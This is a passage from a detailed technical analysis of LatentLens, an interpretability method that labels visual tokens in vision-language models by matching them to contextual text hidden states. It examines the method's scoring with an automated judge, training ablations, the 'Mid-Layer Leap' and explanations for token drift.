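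Because every phrase in the corpus describes a picture, a label can also fit a patch by chance. Chance probably accounts for only a small part of the method's success. After one connector had trained for only 100 steps, a search of the same corpus found fitting labels for about 12% of visual tokens, compared with about 71% at the end of training.

### How large the corpus has to be

Reviewers of the paper asked how much the results depended on the size and choice of the corpus. To test the effect of size, Krojer and colleagues repeated the search with a random subset of the stored states. They used three pairings (OLMo with CLIP, LLaMA3 with SigLIP, and Qwen2 with DINOv2) and averaged over four layers from the input to near the end.

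| Part of the index | Visual tokens with a fitting label |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4% |
| 1% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 71.6% |

The last two figures are practically the same. At 10%, a vocabulary item that had 20 states in a layer has about two left, so having many contexts for each word makes little difference to this score. At 0.1%, at most about 540 states per layer remain for the whole vocabulary, yet more than half of the visual tokens still get a fitting label.

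Such a small index can do so well partly because the score is lenient. A token counts as interpretable if just one of its five words fits, even if that word describes something elsewhere in the picture. Some of the most frequent labels, such as "black", "white" and "foreground", also suit many patches. Krojer and colleagues suggest that a smaller corpus makes the descriptions less precise without changing whether a visual token is interpretable. That is plausible, but the test doesn't measure the loss of precision, because the judge gives only a yes or a no for each token.

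It also doesn't settle the reviewers' question about the choice of corpus, because a random tenth of Visual Genome has the same kinds of objects and the same style of description as the full dataset. Testing that choice would require building an index from different text and scoring the same patches again.

### Rewriting phrases to get closer

Krojer and colleagues also searched for phrases outside the fixed corpus. They took 20 visual tokens that the judge had marked as interpretable at layer 16 of OLMo-7B with CLIP. For each token, they asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, for variations on the five nearest phrases. Each new phrase ended with the matched word, because anything after it could not affect its hidden state. They computed the cosine of each variation with the visual token, kept the best five and used those for the next round. Six rounds of 20 variations produced 120 new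 phrases per visual token.

The best cosine rose in 17 of the 20 cases, and the average gain was 0.017. In one case, the search went from "a white and black peaked building with a peaked roof" (cosine 0.415) to "grand arched beige building" (0.463). In another, it went from "the sign reads dried beef king" to "the placard shows assorted meats", so the matched word changed as well as the context.

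This gain is not surprising, because the procedure tries 120 phrases and selects for the same number it reports. It is also small next to cosines of about 0.4, and no one judged whether the new phrases described the patches better. The ranking of the words is more informative. In 7 of the 20 cases, the final top word had not been first in the original search. For one token, the original five included "building", "facade" and "mansion", and which of these ranks highest can depend on the contexts the index contains for each. The top label is therefore less reliable than the general meaning the five labels share. Krojer and colleagues similarly conclude that, with a cap of 20 contexts per word, some fitting words may rank too low because none of their contexts suits the patch.

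### The released library

Krojer and colleagues have released LatentLens as a Python library, latentlens. According to its README, the library's index is built differently from the one in the paper.

| | Index in the paper | Ready-made indices in the library |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.99 million Visual Genome phrases | 117,000 sentences for about 23,000 concepts |
| Selection of states | random sample, at most 20 per vocabulary item and layer | one state per distinct prefix and layer |
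| Stored layers | 8 | 8 |
| Size per model | about 26 GB | 15 to 32 GB |

The new corpus is meant for any kind of hidden state, not just visual tokens. The developers chose as concepts the words that occur in both WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts. A language model then wrote five sentences of varying length for each concept. Users can also supply their own text to cover medical scans or anything else that Visual Genome lacks.

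Causal masking makes some stored states identical, and prefix deduplication removes the copies. The phrases "a dog on a sofa" and "a dog in the rain" both begin with "a dog", so the hidden state at "dog" is the same vector in both, at every layer. Without deduplication, a random sample of 20 states could include several such copies in place of new contexts. The library stores the state for "a dog" once and keeps the states at both "sofa" and "rain", since their prefixes differ.

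Because of these changes, the paper's figures may not apply to labels from the library. According to the README, a companion paper will validate the new corpus and procedure, and the original Visual Genome pipeline remains available for reproducing the published results.

The library also accepts hidden states of text, but searching with them can be circular. Krojer pointed out to Bau Lab that if the index contains the sentence a word comes from, the word's nearest neighbour is trivially the same word in that sentence. Visual tokens avoid this problem because they have no exact copy in the index.

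For vision-language models with a fine-tuned language model, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the developers computed the ready-made index by running text alone through the fine-tuned weights. A user can search all eight stored layers or choose which to include. For example, searching only layer 8 for a visual token from layer 8 gives a same-layer comparison. The library counts the input embeddings as layer 0, but the ready-made indices begin at layer 1, so they don't allow a same-layer comparison for visual tokens as they enter the model.

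## Scoring how interpretable visual tokens are at each layer

Well-chosen examples don't show how often a lens succeeds, so comparing lenses and layers requires a score. Neo and colleagues count a label as correct only if it matches the object's annotated class. This rule is easy to check, but it rejects other fitting labels and can't score a patch of sky or writing that nobody annotated. Krojer and colleagues instead ask GPT-5, a vision-language model from OpenAI, whether any of a token's labels fits the picture.

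### What the judge decides

For each visual token and each lens, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a red box around the token's patch and the eight patches next to it.
2. Take the top five words from the lens.
3. Give GPT-5 the whole image, with the box, and the five words. It sorts any related words into the three categories below.
4. Count the token as interpretable if at least one word falls into any category.

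| Category | What the word describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | something visible inside the box | an object, a colour, written characters |
| Abstract | something related to the box or the whole image, but not literally visible | "peaceful", "driving", "luxury" |
| Global | something visible only outside the box | an object elsewhere in the picture |

The score for a layer is the percentage of sampled tokens that count as interpretable.

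LatentLens finds whole phrases, but the judge receives only the matched word. Krojer told Bau Lab that the judge was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient when it received the phrases. Using single words also makes the comparison with the other lenses fairer. LatentLens still has what Krojer called "a little advantage," because the judge receives whole words from it but may receive only pieces of words from the other lenses.

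### Agreement with people

To check the judge, Krojer and colleagues labelled 1,020 cases themselves, with an average of 1.8 annotators per case: 360 from the embedding lens, 360 from the logit lens and 300 from LatentLens. They counted a token as interpretable if a majority of its annotators found at least one related word. The judge's labels matched theirs in 84.4% of cases.

Part of any such agreement is luck. Suppose the judge and the annotators each accepted 42% of cases at random. Both would accept 0.42 × 0.42 = 18% of cases and both would reject 0.58 × 0.58 = 34%, so they would agree about 51% of the time without looking at a single image. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

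κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. With pₒ = 0.844 and pₑ = 0.513, kappa is 0.331/0.487 = 0.68. Krojer and colleagues report this value and call it substantial.

Pooling the three lenses probably makes the judge's task look easier than it is. Suppose people accept 70% of LatentLens results, 30% of embedding-lens results and 25% of logit-lens results. A rule that ignored the image, accepted every LatentLens result and rejected the rest would agree with them in 72% of cases, for a kappa of 0.38. The judge doesn't know which lens produced the words, but code fragments are easy to reject. A separate kappa for each lens would show how well the judge makes the harder decision of whether an ordinary English word fits a particular patch.

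A listener at Bau Lab also questioned Krojer's use of a model as a judge, since he had just argued that current models are poor at visual reasoning. Krojer answered that this task is much easier, because the judge only has to notice, say, that a building has pillars. The judge's agreement with people supports him, although those people were the method's developers.

### What the lenient rule does to the score

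The rule gives a label several ways to pass. In a grid of 24 × 24 patches, the box covers only 1.6% of the image, but that is nine times the area of the patch itself. The token also gets five attempts. If each of five unrelated words has a probability q of fitting by luck, the token passes with probability

1 − (1 − q)⁵

The share of tokens that pass is 12% when q is 2.5%, 23% when q is 5%, and 41% when q is 10%. The right value of q depends on the words, because "white" fits some part of many photographs while "giraffe" fits few.

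A random-word baseline would measure this luck. For each lens, one would draw five words at random from its own candidates and give them to the judge with the same boxed patch. The baselines would probably differ between lenses, because every candidate in LatentLens comes from a description of a photograph, whereas the embedding matrix also contains items such as ".urlencoded", which suit hardly any patch. A better control would give each patch the five words that the lens produced for a patch in another photograph. Frequent labels would then be as frequent in the control as in the real results, so the difference between the two scores would show how much the labels depend on the image.

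The global category loosens the rule further, because a word can count as related without describing anything in the box. One reason to allow this is that the vision encoder has already mixed information among the patches, but a score that includes such words can't show that a token represents its own patch. Krojer and colleagues report that 11 to 15% of the related words were global, about the same share were abstract, and the rest were concrete. If the same proportions held for tokens, dropping the global category would lower a score of 68% to about 58 to 60%. This estimate is rough, because a token would stop counting as interpretable only if all its accepted words were global.

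### Scores for three lenses in nine models

Krojer and colleagues paired each of three language models (OLMo-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B) with each of three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2), giving nine frozen models. They trained each connector on about 96,000 examples from PixMo-Cap, with captions averaging 167 words. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) created this dataset by asking people to describe images aloud for 60 to 90 seconds, then using a text-only language model to turn the transcripts into captions.

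The test used 100 patches sampled from 100 images outside the training set. It scored each model at nine layers, from the input to near the end, which took 24,300 calls to the judge for the three lenses. With 100 patches, a score of 70% at one layer has a margin of error of plus or minus about nine percentage points, so small rises and dips along a curve mean little.

The three lenses give very different curves:

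- **Embedding lens.** The result depends on the language model. With OLMo, 34 to 62% of visual tokens are interpretable from the input onwards. With Qwen2, only a small fraction are, at any layer.
- **Logit lens.** Scores are low in the early layers and rise steeply towards the end in most models. Krojer told Bau Lab that the best reach about 80% in late layers, while some stay very low throughout.
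- **LatentLens.** Scores are high at every layer, from about 60% in the lowest model to about 80% in the highest.

The embedding lens's success with OLMo surprised the team, who had assumed from earlier work that visual tokens would not resemble embedding rows. Many of the words fitted even though their cosine similarities were only about 0.07 to 0.15, so a fixed cosine threshold can't replace the judge.

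The gap between the lenses can be large when averaged over layers. The table covers the four models on which Krojer and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, which did little to close the gap. The last column gives GPT-4o's rating of each model's captions, from 1 to 10.

| Language model and encoder | Logit lens (%) | LatentLens (%) | Caption quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP | 7.1 | 62.3 | 6.95 |
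| LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | 7.2 | 77.4 | 4.46 |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8 | 74.3 | 6.77 |
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3 | 72.3 | 6.60 |

The two lenses differ by 38 to 70 points, which is more than any plausible error in the judge would explain. It is less clear what a high score means for the model. With LLaMA3, visual tokens from DINOv2 are more often interpretable than those from SigLIP, but DINOv2 leads to much worse captions. Krojer and colleagues found no correlation between interpretability and caption quality across their models.

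One explanation is the wording of the labels. When an image contains writing, LatentLens usually finds the written word if the encoder is CLIP, but general words such as "letter" or "screenshot" if it is DINOv2. The judge accepts both kinds of label, though only the first would help a model read a sign. Because the percentage measures how often labels are acceptable, a model can score well with labels that give little detail.

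The proportions of concrete, abstract and global words among the labels also stay nearly constant across the layers of the frozen models. Colour words are an exception, falling from 5–6% of the labels in early layers to about 3% in late ones. Krojer and colleagues conclude that the frozen language model does not gradually replace concrete visual content with abstract ideas. The data fit this conclusion, but a corpus of picture descriptions contains few abstract words to match.

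### Models that people use

Reviewers wanted evidence from more than one model outside the controlled experiment, so Krojer and colleagues increased the number of off-the-shelf models from one to six. In the first, Qwen2-VL-7B, LatentLens finds interpretable labels for 60 to 73% of visual tokens, depending on the layer. Qwen2-VL-7B's language model is fine-tuned, so high scores don't require a frozen one.

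Averaged over all 15 models and all tested layers, LatentLens scores 68%, compared with 32% for the embedding lens and 24% for the logit lens. The paper's abstract states that LatentLens makes a majority of visual tokens interpretable in every model and at every layer, but the results for two of the six off-the-shelf models contradict this. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B average only 33 to 35%, so each must have at least one layer below 50%.

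If the overall 68% gives each model equal weight, the other 13 models average about 73%. The claim therefore fairly describes most of the models, but not all of them. Both exceptions have more than 30 billion weights, while the controlled models use language models with 7 or 8 billion. Two cases are too few to show that size caused the low scores, especially as their training also differed. The scores may also understate how interpretable the tokens are, because another method, the verbalization lens, gave a score 40.5 points higher on LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

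Krojer and colleagues also remark that the Molmo models they tested have an OLMo backbone, meaning that OLMo is the language model inside them. Deitke and colleagues, who built the Molmo family, describe four versions:

| Molmo model | Language model |
|---|---|
| MolmoE-1B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
| Molmo-7B-O | OLMo-7B |
| Molmo-7B-D | Qwen2 7B |
| Molmo-72B | Qwen2 72B |

The remark is therefore wrong for Molmo-7B-D and Molmo-72B. In the controlled experiment, the embedding lens worked far better with OLMo than with Qwen2, so if it works well on a Molmo model built on Qwen2, OLMo can't be the reason. The reason might be training on images, since Deitke and colleagues updated all the weights, including the language model's, in every version of Molmo.

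### What happens when the training changes

Krojer and colleagues retrained one pairing, OLMo-7B with CLIP, under different conditions to see whether a patch would keep the same labels whatever the training. If it did, visual tokens might be something like raw input that doesn't depend on the task. The table gives LatentLens scores averaged over layers, and how many of the original top five words and phrases reappear.

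| Change to the training | Score (%) | Change in points | Words shared | Phrases shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | | | |
| Different random seed | 72.7 | +0.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Linear connector instead of an MLP | 72.1 | −0.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Only the first sentence of each caption | 69.8 | −2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Language model not frozen | 77.8 | +5.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Spatial task, language model frozen | 38.1 | −34.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
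| Spatial task, language model not frozen | 42.1 | −30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Changing the seed alters only the connector's starting weights and the order of the training data, yet it replaces half of the top five words, mostly with words of similar meaning. Many connectors are evidently about equally good, and whether a patch comes out as "building" or "facade" is partly an accident of training. The seed result is also a baseline for the other rows. The overlap of 2.1 words with a linear connector is only 0.4 below the 2.5 words found when only the seed changes.

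A linear connector does as well as an MLP, although a linear map can rotate and stretch the encoder's vectors but can't bend the space to align unrelated arrangements. The directions that separate one kind of patch from another in CLIP must therefore already correspond fairly well to directions in the language model. Merullo and colleagues inferred this from captions, and the labels now support it with evidence from inside the language model. The short-caption result shows that the resemblance doesn't depend on long descriptions, because one sentence per image is nearly enough.

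Differences of a point or two are too small to interpret. When Krojer and colleagues repeated the original training to save checkpoints, the finished connector scored 71.3%, a point lower than before. The 5.5-point gain without freezing is more likely to be real, though it comes from one run. Visual tokens became slightly more word-like in that run, so freezing is not what forces them to resemble text. Krojer and colleagues had thought the score might go either way, because an unfrozen language model could have adapted to visual tokens that look less like words.

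The spatial task, in which the model answers "Where is [object]?" with "top" or "bottom", made by far the largest difference. None of the original labels remain, so visual tokens do depend on the task. Krojer and colleagues conclude that interpretable tokens require a language-based task such as captioning. The experiment supports a role for captions, but a caption also gives the model many words to learn from, whereas the spatial task gives it only one of two words. Training a model to name the object in a single word would help separate the effect of language from that of the amount of text.

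Having to produce words is probably not enough either. In an early experiment, the team trained models on mosaics of coloured squares, with the colour names in order as the target text. The embedding lens found fewer interpretable labels in the mosaics than in natural photographs, although the team had expected it to find colour words at the squares.

The spatial task also reveals how high the score can go with poor labels. The words that pass are the same few general ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside", and yet the model scores 38.1%. That is about three times the 12% that Krojer and colleagues call near-random, and more than the averages for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Suppose a share t of tokens has a truly informative label and the others pass at a background rate b. The score s is then t + (1 − t)b, so

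t = (s − b) / (1 − b)

For the original score of 72.3%, t is 69% if b is 12%, and 55% if b is 38%. The true background rate for a captioning model is unknown, but even at 38%, more than half of its visual tokens would have an informative label.

### When interpretable tokens appear during training

The repeated run also shows how the scores develop:

| Training step | Examples seen | All nine layers (%) | Layers 0–1 (%) | Layers 2–31 (%) |
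|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 11.3 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 28.1 | 67.0 | 17.0 |
| 6,000 | 48,000 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| 12,000 | 96,000 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.4 |

At step 1,000, about 8% of the way through training, the two earliest layers have almost reached their final score, while the deeper layers' scores have barely changed. Krojer and colleagues write that alignment forms at the input and later propagates to deeper layers. Only the connector changes between checkpoints, so the deeper layers' scores rise because the connector produces different tokens. Its tokens at step 1,000 resemble fitting words when they enter the language model but lose the resemblance as the blocks process them, whereas by step 6,000 they keep it.

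A connector might achieve this by making its vectors longer, so that the blocks change their direction less, or by using directions that the blocks don't change. Measuring the length of the visual tokens at each checkpoint would help to decide between these explanations. A fitting label at layer 0 does not guarantee one at later layers, and a researcher who looked only at the input would have thought training was nearly finished at step 1,000. It would also be useful to measure caption quality at step 1,000, because if the captions were already good, the model evidently would not need interpretable tokens in its deeper layers.

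### Whether an interpretable label matters to the model

A label can fit the picture even if it has no bearing on what the model does. One of the paper's reviewers at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, objected that the top five words might be a side effect, with no influence on the model's output. This objection concerns what interpretability researchers call faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what produces the model's behaviour.

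The geometry easily allows such a side effect. If a visual token has a cosine of 0.4 with its nearest text state, the component in that direction accounts for 0.4² = 16% of the token's squared length. Later blocks might use the other 84%, which the label may not describe at all, or they might just as well use the 16%, and we can't tell which from a similarity score.

Krojer and colleagues list as a limitation that they do not know whether the labels matter to the output. Before submitting the paper, they tried to find out by removing some of the more interpretable tokens or some of the less interpretable ones, for example 30%, and comparing the effects on captions. They used cosine similarity as a stand-in for interpretability. Krojer told Bau Lab that the uninterpretable tokens were more useful than the interpretable ones in some models and much less useful in others. The team left these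 results out of the paper because it considered them too preliminary.

Even a clear result would have answered only part of the objection. Removing a token removes everything in it, not only the part that resembles a word, so the test can show that the token matters but not that its label describes the part that matters. In their account of the review, Krojer and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which is to push visual tokens towards different text neighbours and see whether the caption or answer changes accordingly. They expect it often would.

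In their main reply to the reviewer, they argue that a hurried final section on practical benefits can do more harm than good, and that interpretability papers also often fail by testing only one or two models. They conclude that a paper may focus on establishing a pattern across many models and leave the effects to a separate paper, provided that it claims little about them. Two of the four reviewers raised their scores by a point during the discussion, and the conference accepted the paper.

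This is a good defence of the measurements, because the finding that most visual tokens in these models lie near a fitting word doesn't depend on how the model uses them. It is a weaker defence of the conclusions that Krojer and colleagues draw. They write that the results help explain why a language model needs so little change to process images. In a summary for lay readers, they say they had hypothesized that a text model can make sense of images only by translating them into meaningful words, and that the hypothesis "proved correct". These claims are about how the model works, so they require evidence that it relies on the resemblance between visual tokens and words. The caption scores are a reason for caution, since LLaMA3 wrote much better captions with SigLIP than with DINOv2 even though fewer visual tokens were interpretable with SigLIP.

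## Which text layers early visual tokens resemble

LatentLens returns a word and a layer number for each neighbour of a visual token. The word suggests what the token contains, and the layer number suggests what stage of text processing it resembles. A search confined to one text layer could not reveal that stage.

### Counting the layers of the neighbours

Krojer and colleagues take the visual tokens at one layer, find the five nearest text states for each, and count how many come from each stored text layer. For N visual tokens at layer ℓ, the share that belongs to text layer ℓ′ is

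share(ℓ, ℓ′) = (neighbours from text layer ℓ′) / 5N

If one token's neighbours come from layers 8, 8, 16, 8 and 4, the token adds three to the count for layer 8 and one each to the counts for layers 4 and 16. Repeating this at every tested visual layer gives a grid, shown as a heatmap. If visual tokens went through the same stages as words, the largest shares would lie on the diagonal, where ℓ′ = ℓ.

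In the July 2026 version of the paper, early visual tokens are off the diagonal:

| Model | Visual tokens at layer 0 resemble | Visual tokens at later layers resemble |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B with SigLIP, frozen | mostly text layer 8 | their own layer, from about layer 8 on |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP, frozen | text layer 16 | text layer 16 throughout |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuned | text layer 4 | their own layer, from layer 1 on |

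Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. They also report it for all six off-the-shelf models. In the LLaMA3 pairings, the visual tokens most resemble the same text layer almost throughout the model. They infer that the connector learns to produce something like a word's meaning in context rather than its vector in the embedding matrix.

The "middle" layers vary widely in relative depth. Layer 8 is a quarter of the way through OLMo's 32 blocks, layer 16 is more than halfway through Qwen2's 28, and layer 4 is a seventh of the way through Qwen2-VL. OLMo and Qwen2 used the same frozen image encoder, so the difference between them must come from the language model or the connector trained for it.

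The counts also don't show how closely a token matches other layers compared with its best match. A token whose best cosine is 0.31 at layer 8 and 0.30 at layer 4 looks the same in the heatmap as one with 0.31 and 0.10. Plotting the best cosine for each text layer would show the difference.

Results from Qwen2-VL hint that the margins can be small. Between layers 0 and 1, its visual tokens switch from resembling text layer 4 to resembling text layer 1. Yet the cosine between a visual token and its own layer-0 state starts at 0.96, presumably at layer 1, so the token turns by only about 16 degrees. One possible reason for the switch is that the first block adds a similar component to every position, whether patch or word. Visual tokens and words at layer 1 would then look alike partly because both have just passed through that block.

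### Layers missing from the index

Part of the leap follows from the choice of stored layers. Krojer and colleagues test visual tokens at the eight layers in the reference index (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end) and at layer 0, which the index lacks. Visual tokens at layer 0 would therefore match a later text layer whatever they contained. But the choice of stored layers doesn't explain why they match layer 8 more than layers 1, 2 and 4.

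Layer 0 would be easy to include, since a same-layer comparison there is the embedding lens. Including it would probably not change the result for OLMo with CLIP, where Krojer and colleagues describe the embedding lens's cosines as much lower than those LatentLens finds. They don't report how layer 0 would compare for the other pairings.

The gaps between stored layers also affect which layers visual tokens appear to match. If a token's best text layer is missing from the index, assume that the token matches the nearest stored layer instead. In a model with 32 blocks, layers 8 and 16 would then cover 14 of the 32 depths from 0 to 31, while layers 1, 2 and 4 would cover 6.5 (counting a tie as half). Tokens with best layers spread evenly over all depths would match layer 8 or 16 about 44% of the time. A match with layer 8 could mean a best layer anywhere from about 6 to 12, and a match with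 layer 16 could mean one from about 12 to 20. Storing every layer for 1% of the text states would take only about one gigabyte, judging by the 250 megabytes that Krojer and colleagues give for eight layers.

The middle layers could also supply the closest match more often simply because their candidates are more varied. A search tends to find a better match among many candidates than among a few, and candidates that are nearly identical add little to the choice. Each stored layer keeps up to 20 states per vocabulary item, so the number of candidates is nearly equal across layers, but their variety differs with depth. At layer 1, the states of "white" from 20 phrases have been through one block and are probably still much alike. By layer 8, they have taken in 20 different contexts and may point in quite different directions.

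Keeping one state per vocabulary item in each layer, always from the same phrase, would remove this advantage. It would also make layer 0 comparable with the other layers, since it already has only one state per item. Krojer and colleagues partly made this change when they tested with a tenth of the index, but they report only how many labels fit, not which layers the labels came from.

### Shared directions and hubs

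Anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to share a component, can also favour one text layer over the others. If visual tokens happen to contain the component shared by the states of one text layer, their similarity to every state in that layer rises relative to states from other layers.

Suppose a visual token is h = (4, 3, 0) and the average visual token is (4, 0, 0). The average text state is (4, 0, 0) at layer 16 and zero at layer 2. All the vectors in the table have length 5. The last column gives the cosine between h and each candidate after subtracting the average visual token from h and the layer's average text state from the candidate.

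| Candidate | Stored state | Cosine with h | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clocks" at layer 2 | (0, 5, 0) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| "clocks" at layer 16 | (4, 1.8, 2.4) | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| "grass" at layer 16 | (4, 0, 3) | 0.64 | 0.00 |

Without centring, both layer-16 states, including the one for an unrelated word, rank above "clocks" at layer 2. Centring moves "clocks" at layer 2 to first place. The top word is "clocks" in both cases, so the shared component changes the layer of the best match but not its word. The automated judge's high scores therefore don't show that the layer numbers are right, because a search could find a fitting word for nearly every patch and still take it from the wrong layer.

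Krojer and colleagues checked for one form of this problem, "rogue dimensions", which are a few entries of a vector so large that they dominate its cosine with everything else. For each pairing, they took the visual token with the largest norm and plotted its 3,584 or 4,096 entries. The values followed a bell curve with no extreme outliers, and the researchers found no systematic evidence of rogue dimensions.

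This check covers only one unusual visual token per pairing and none of the text states that visual tokens are compared with. A shared component can also be spread evenly over thousands of entries. Every histogram would then look like a bell curve, but the component could still determine which layer matches best. Krojer and colleagues also mention many experiments on anisotropy that they left out of the paper. These made the first author doubt the common view that images and text occupy separate narrow cones inside a language model, but they don't replace centring the layers in this search.

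A related problem comes from hubs, which are vectors that are near neighbours of very many others. A state close to the average direction of its layer is a natural candidate. A handful of hubs at layer 16 could be the nearest neighbours of visual tokens from every depth and every kind of image. In early work with the embedding lens, Krojer and colleagues noticed that tokens without a fitting label often had the same nearest neighbours. Either hubs or nearly identical visual tokens would produce this pattern.

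No word dominates the labels that the judge accepted. The most frequent, "black", occurs 201 times across ten models, which would be less than half a percent of all neighbours if the tally includes every tested layer. But hubs are more likely among the rejected labels. Counting how often each stored state appears for each layer would show whether a few states produce the leap.

The most useful control, which Krojer and colleagues do not report, would be the same heatmap for text. A researcher would take words from sentences that are not in the index, treat their hidden states as if they were visual tokens, and count how many of their neighbours come from each layer. They would first have to remove phrases that begin with the same words from the index, because those phrases contain exact copies of the hidden states being tested. If words at layer 0 mostly matched text layer 1 while visual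 tokens at layer 0 matched layer 8, the jump to a later layer would be specific to images. If words also matched layer 8, the cause would be the index or the geometry of that layer.

The results give some evidence against a purely geometric explanation. In OLMo with SigLIP, visual tokens in the second half of the model best match text from their own layer, so layer 8 is not the closest match for every visual token. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2 with SigLIP, where layer 16 is the closest match at every depth. A hub would produce this pattern, but so would visual tokens that hardly change as they pass through the model.

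### How far visual tokens turn

Token drift measures that change. Krojer and colleagues compute

cos(h(ℓ), h(0))

for each token, comparing its state at layer ℓ with its own state at the input, and average over tokens. A value near 1 means little drift. In the frozen models, text tokens often fall below 0.4 by layer 4, while visual tokens often stay above 0.8 through the middle layers. Krojer told Bau Lab that in some pairings the visual tokens hardly change at all or change only near the end, and that they change somewhat more in the pairings with OLMo.

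Krojer and colleagues attribute this to the vision encoder, which has already mixed information among patches. Visual tokens therefore enter the language model "pre-contextualized", in a state like that of a word after several blocks have added its context, and the model has little processing left to do on them.

They write that this minimal drift explains the Mid-Layer Leap, but the leap is already present at layer 0, before any drift. Low drift does explain why the match lasts. If a visual token in Qwen2 points in nearly the same direction at every layer, its nearest text states will also stay nearly the same. The unbroken match with layer 16 is therefore closer to one observation repeated nine times than to nine separate ones.

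In the fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, the visual tokens rotate much further. Their cosine similarity with the input falls from 0.96 to 0.10, while that of the text tokens starts at 0.15 and stays low. The visual tokens eventually rotate about as far as the text tokens, but they do so later. This fits the heatmaps, where the visual tokens that rotate more also follow the diagonal.

A different measure, centred kernel alignment, shows similar timing. It compares the pattern of similarities among all tokens at one layer with the pattern at another. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026) used it in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*. They fine-tuned a vision encoder, a connector and a small Qwen2.5 language model together and tested the resulting model on questions about charts. Text tokens changed most in the early layers and visual tokens in the later ones. The measure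 subtracts the average token, so a component common to all tokens can't explain this result.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues, however, describe early visual tokens as raw signals that lack linguistic structure when they enter the language model, which gradually reshapes them. Their model was fine-tuned and much smaller, so both descriptions could be right, each for its own model. But the disagreement shows that we can't tell from late change alone whether a visual token was nearly finished when it entered.

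They also trained two variants in which a separate connector supplies visual vectors to each layer. In these variants, the visual vectors changed abruptly from one layer to the next, while the text tokens still changed smoothly. Visual tokens in the usual design therefore change smoothly at least partly because each block adds to the vector it received.

Average drift can also hide exceptions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Fan and colleagues found that one kind of sink token turns sharply in the second block to point in almost the same direction as the beginning-of-sequence token. A small group like this would barely change an average over hundreds of visual tokens.

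### Why long vectors turn slowly

A listener at Bau Lab suggested a simpler reason for low drift: the visual token vectors have very large norms. Each block normalises its input but adds its update to the unnormalised vector, so the update doesn't grow in proportion to the vector and changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Bias*, work this out for models that normalise in this way, a design known as pre-norm. If an update has length C and makes an angle φ with the hidden state h, it turns h by an angle θ, where

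tan θ = C sin φ / (‖h‖ + C cos φ)

For an update at right angles to h, this becomes tan θ = C/‖h‖. An update of length 5 turns a vector of length 100 by about 3 degrees and a vector of length 5 by 45 degrees. The table also shows the effect of eight such updates, all at right angles to the vector and to one another.

| Length of the vector at the start | Cosine with the start after one update | Cosine after eight updates |
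|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| 5 | 0.707 | 0.333 |

These numbers resemble the measured drift of visual and text tokens, even though the calculation does not depend on what the vectors mean. The vectors' length alone could therefore produce the pattern that Krojer and colleagues attribute to earlier contextualization.

Their own measurements show that visual tokens are longer than text tokens in all nine pairings, often by a factor of 10 to 100, as the length explanation requires. The longest visual tokens have a length of about 1,000 in the pairings with OLMo, while some exceed 100,000 with LLaMA3 and Qwen2. Krojer reports that the tokens turn more in the OLMo pairings, which fits the explanation's prediction that shorter tokens turn more. But the maximum length is a poor guide to the length of a typical token, so a better test would compare the median length with the drift in each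 pairing.

With LLaMA3, the longest visual tokens occur at layer 0, before any block has added to them. Krojer and colleagues suggest that such lengths come from the connector or the vision encoder. The encoder is frozen and the same for all three language models, so any difference between them at layer 0 must come from the connector.

Li and colleagues measured visual tokens after the connector in four widely used models and compared them with the models' text embeddings:

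| Model | Average length of visual tokens | Average length of text embeddings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.0 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.9 | 0.86 | 66 |
| Kimi-VL | 4.8 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.6 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

The cosine between a token's states at consecutive layers measured how quickly the state changed direction. Visual tokens changed direction more slowly than text tokens in all four models, and the difference was larger in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, where the lengths of visual and text states differ most.

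This cosine should be compared with drift carefully, because drift accumulates. If each block turns a token in a new direction, the cosines of the steps multiply. A cosine of 0.99 per block gives 0.85 after 16 blocks, and 0.8 per block gives 0.41 after four. Even 0.92 per block leaves a cosine of about 0.1 after 27 blocks, so a visual token can turn slowly at each step and still end up far from where it started.

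Ovis 2.5 appears to be a counterexample. It represents patches with a visual vocabulary whose entries have an average length of 64, compared with 1.38 for its text embeddings. Yet its visual and text tokens change direction at nearly the same rate. Li and colleagues suggest that a discrete vocabulary may reduce the effect of length.

A simpler answer may be that the length they report is that of the vocabulary entries, not the visual tokens. Ovis forms each visual token as a weighted average of these entries, and an average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors. For example, if 100 entries of length 64 were equally weighted and at right angles to one another, their average would have a length of 6.4. Measuring the visual tokens that enter the language model would show whether Ovis contradicts the length explanation.

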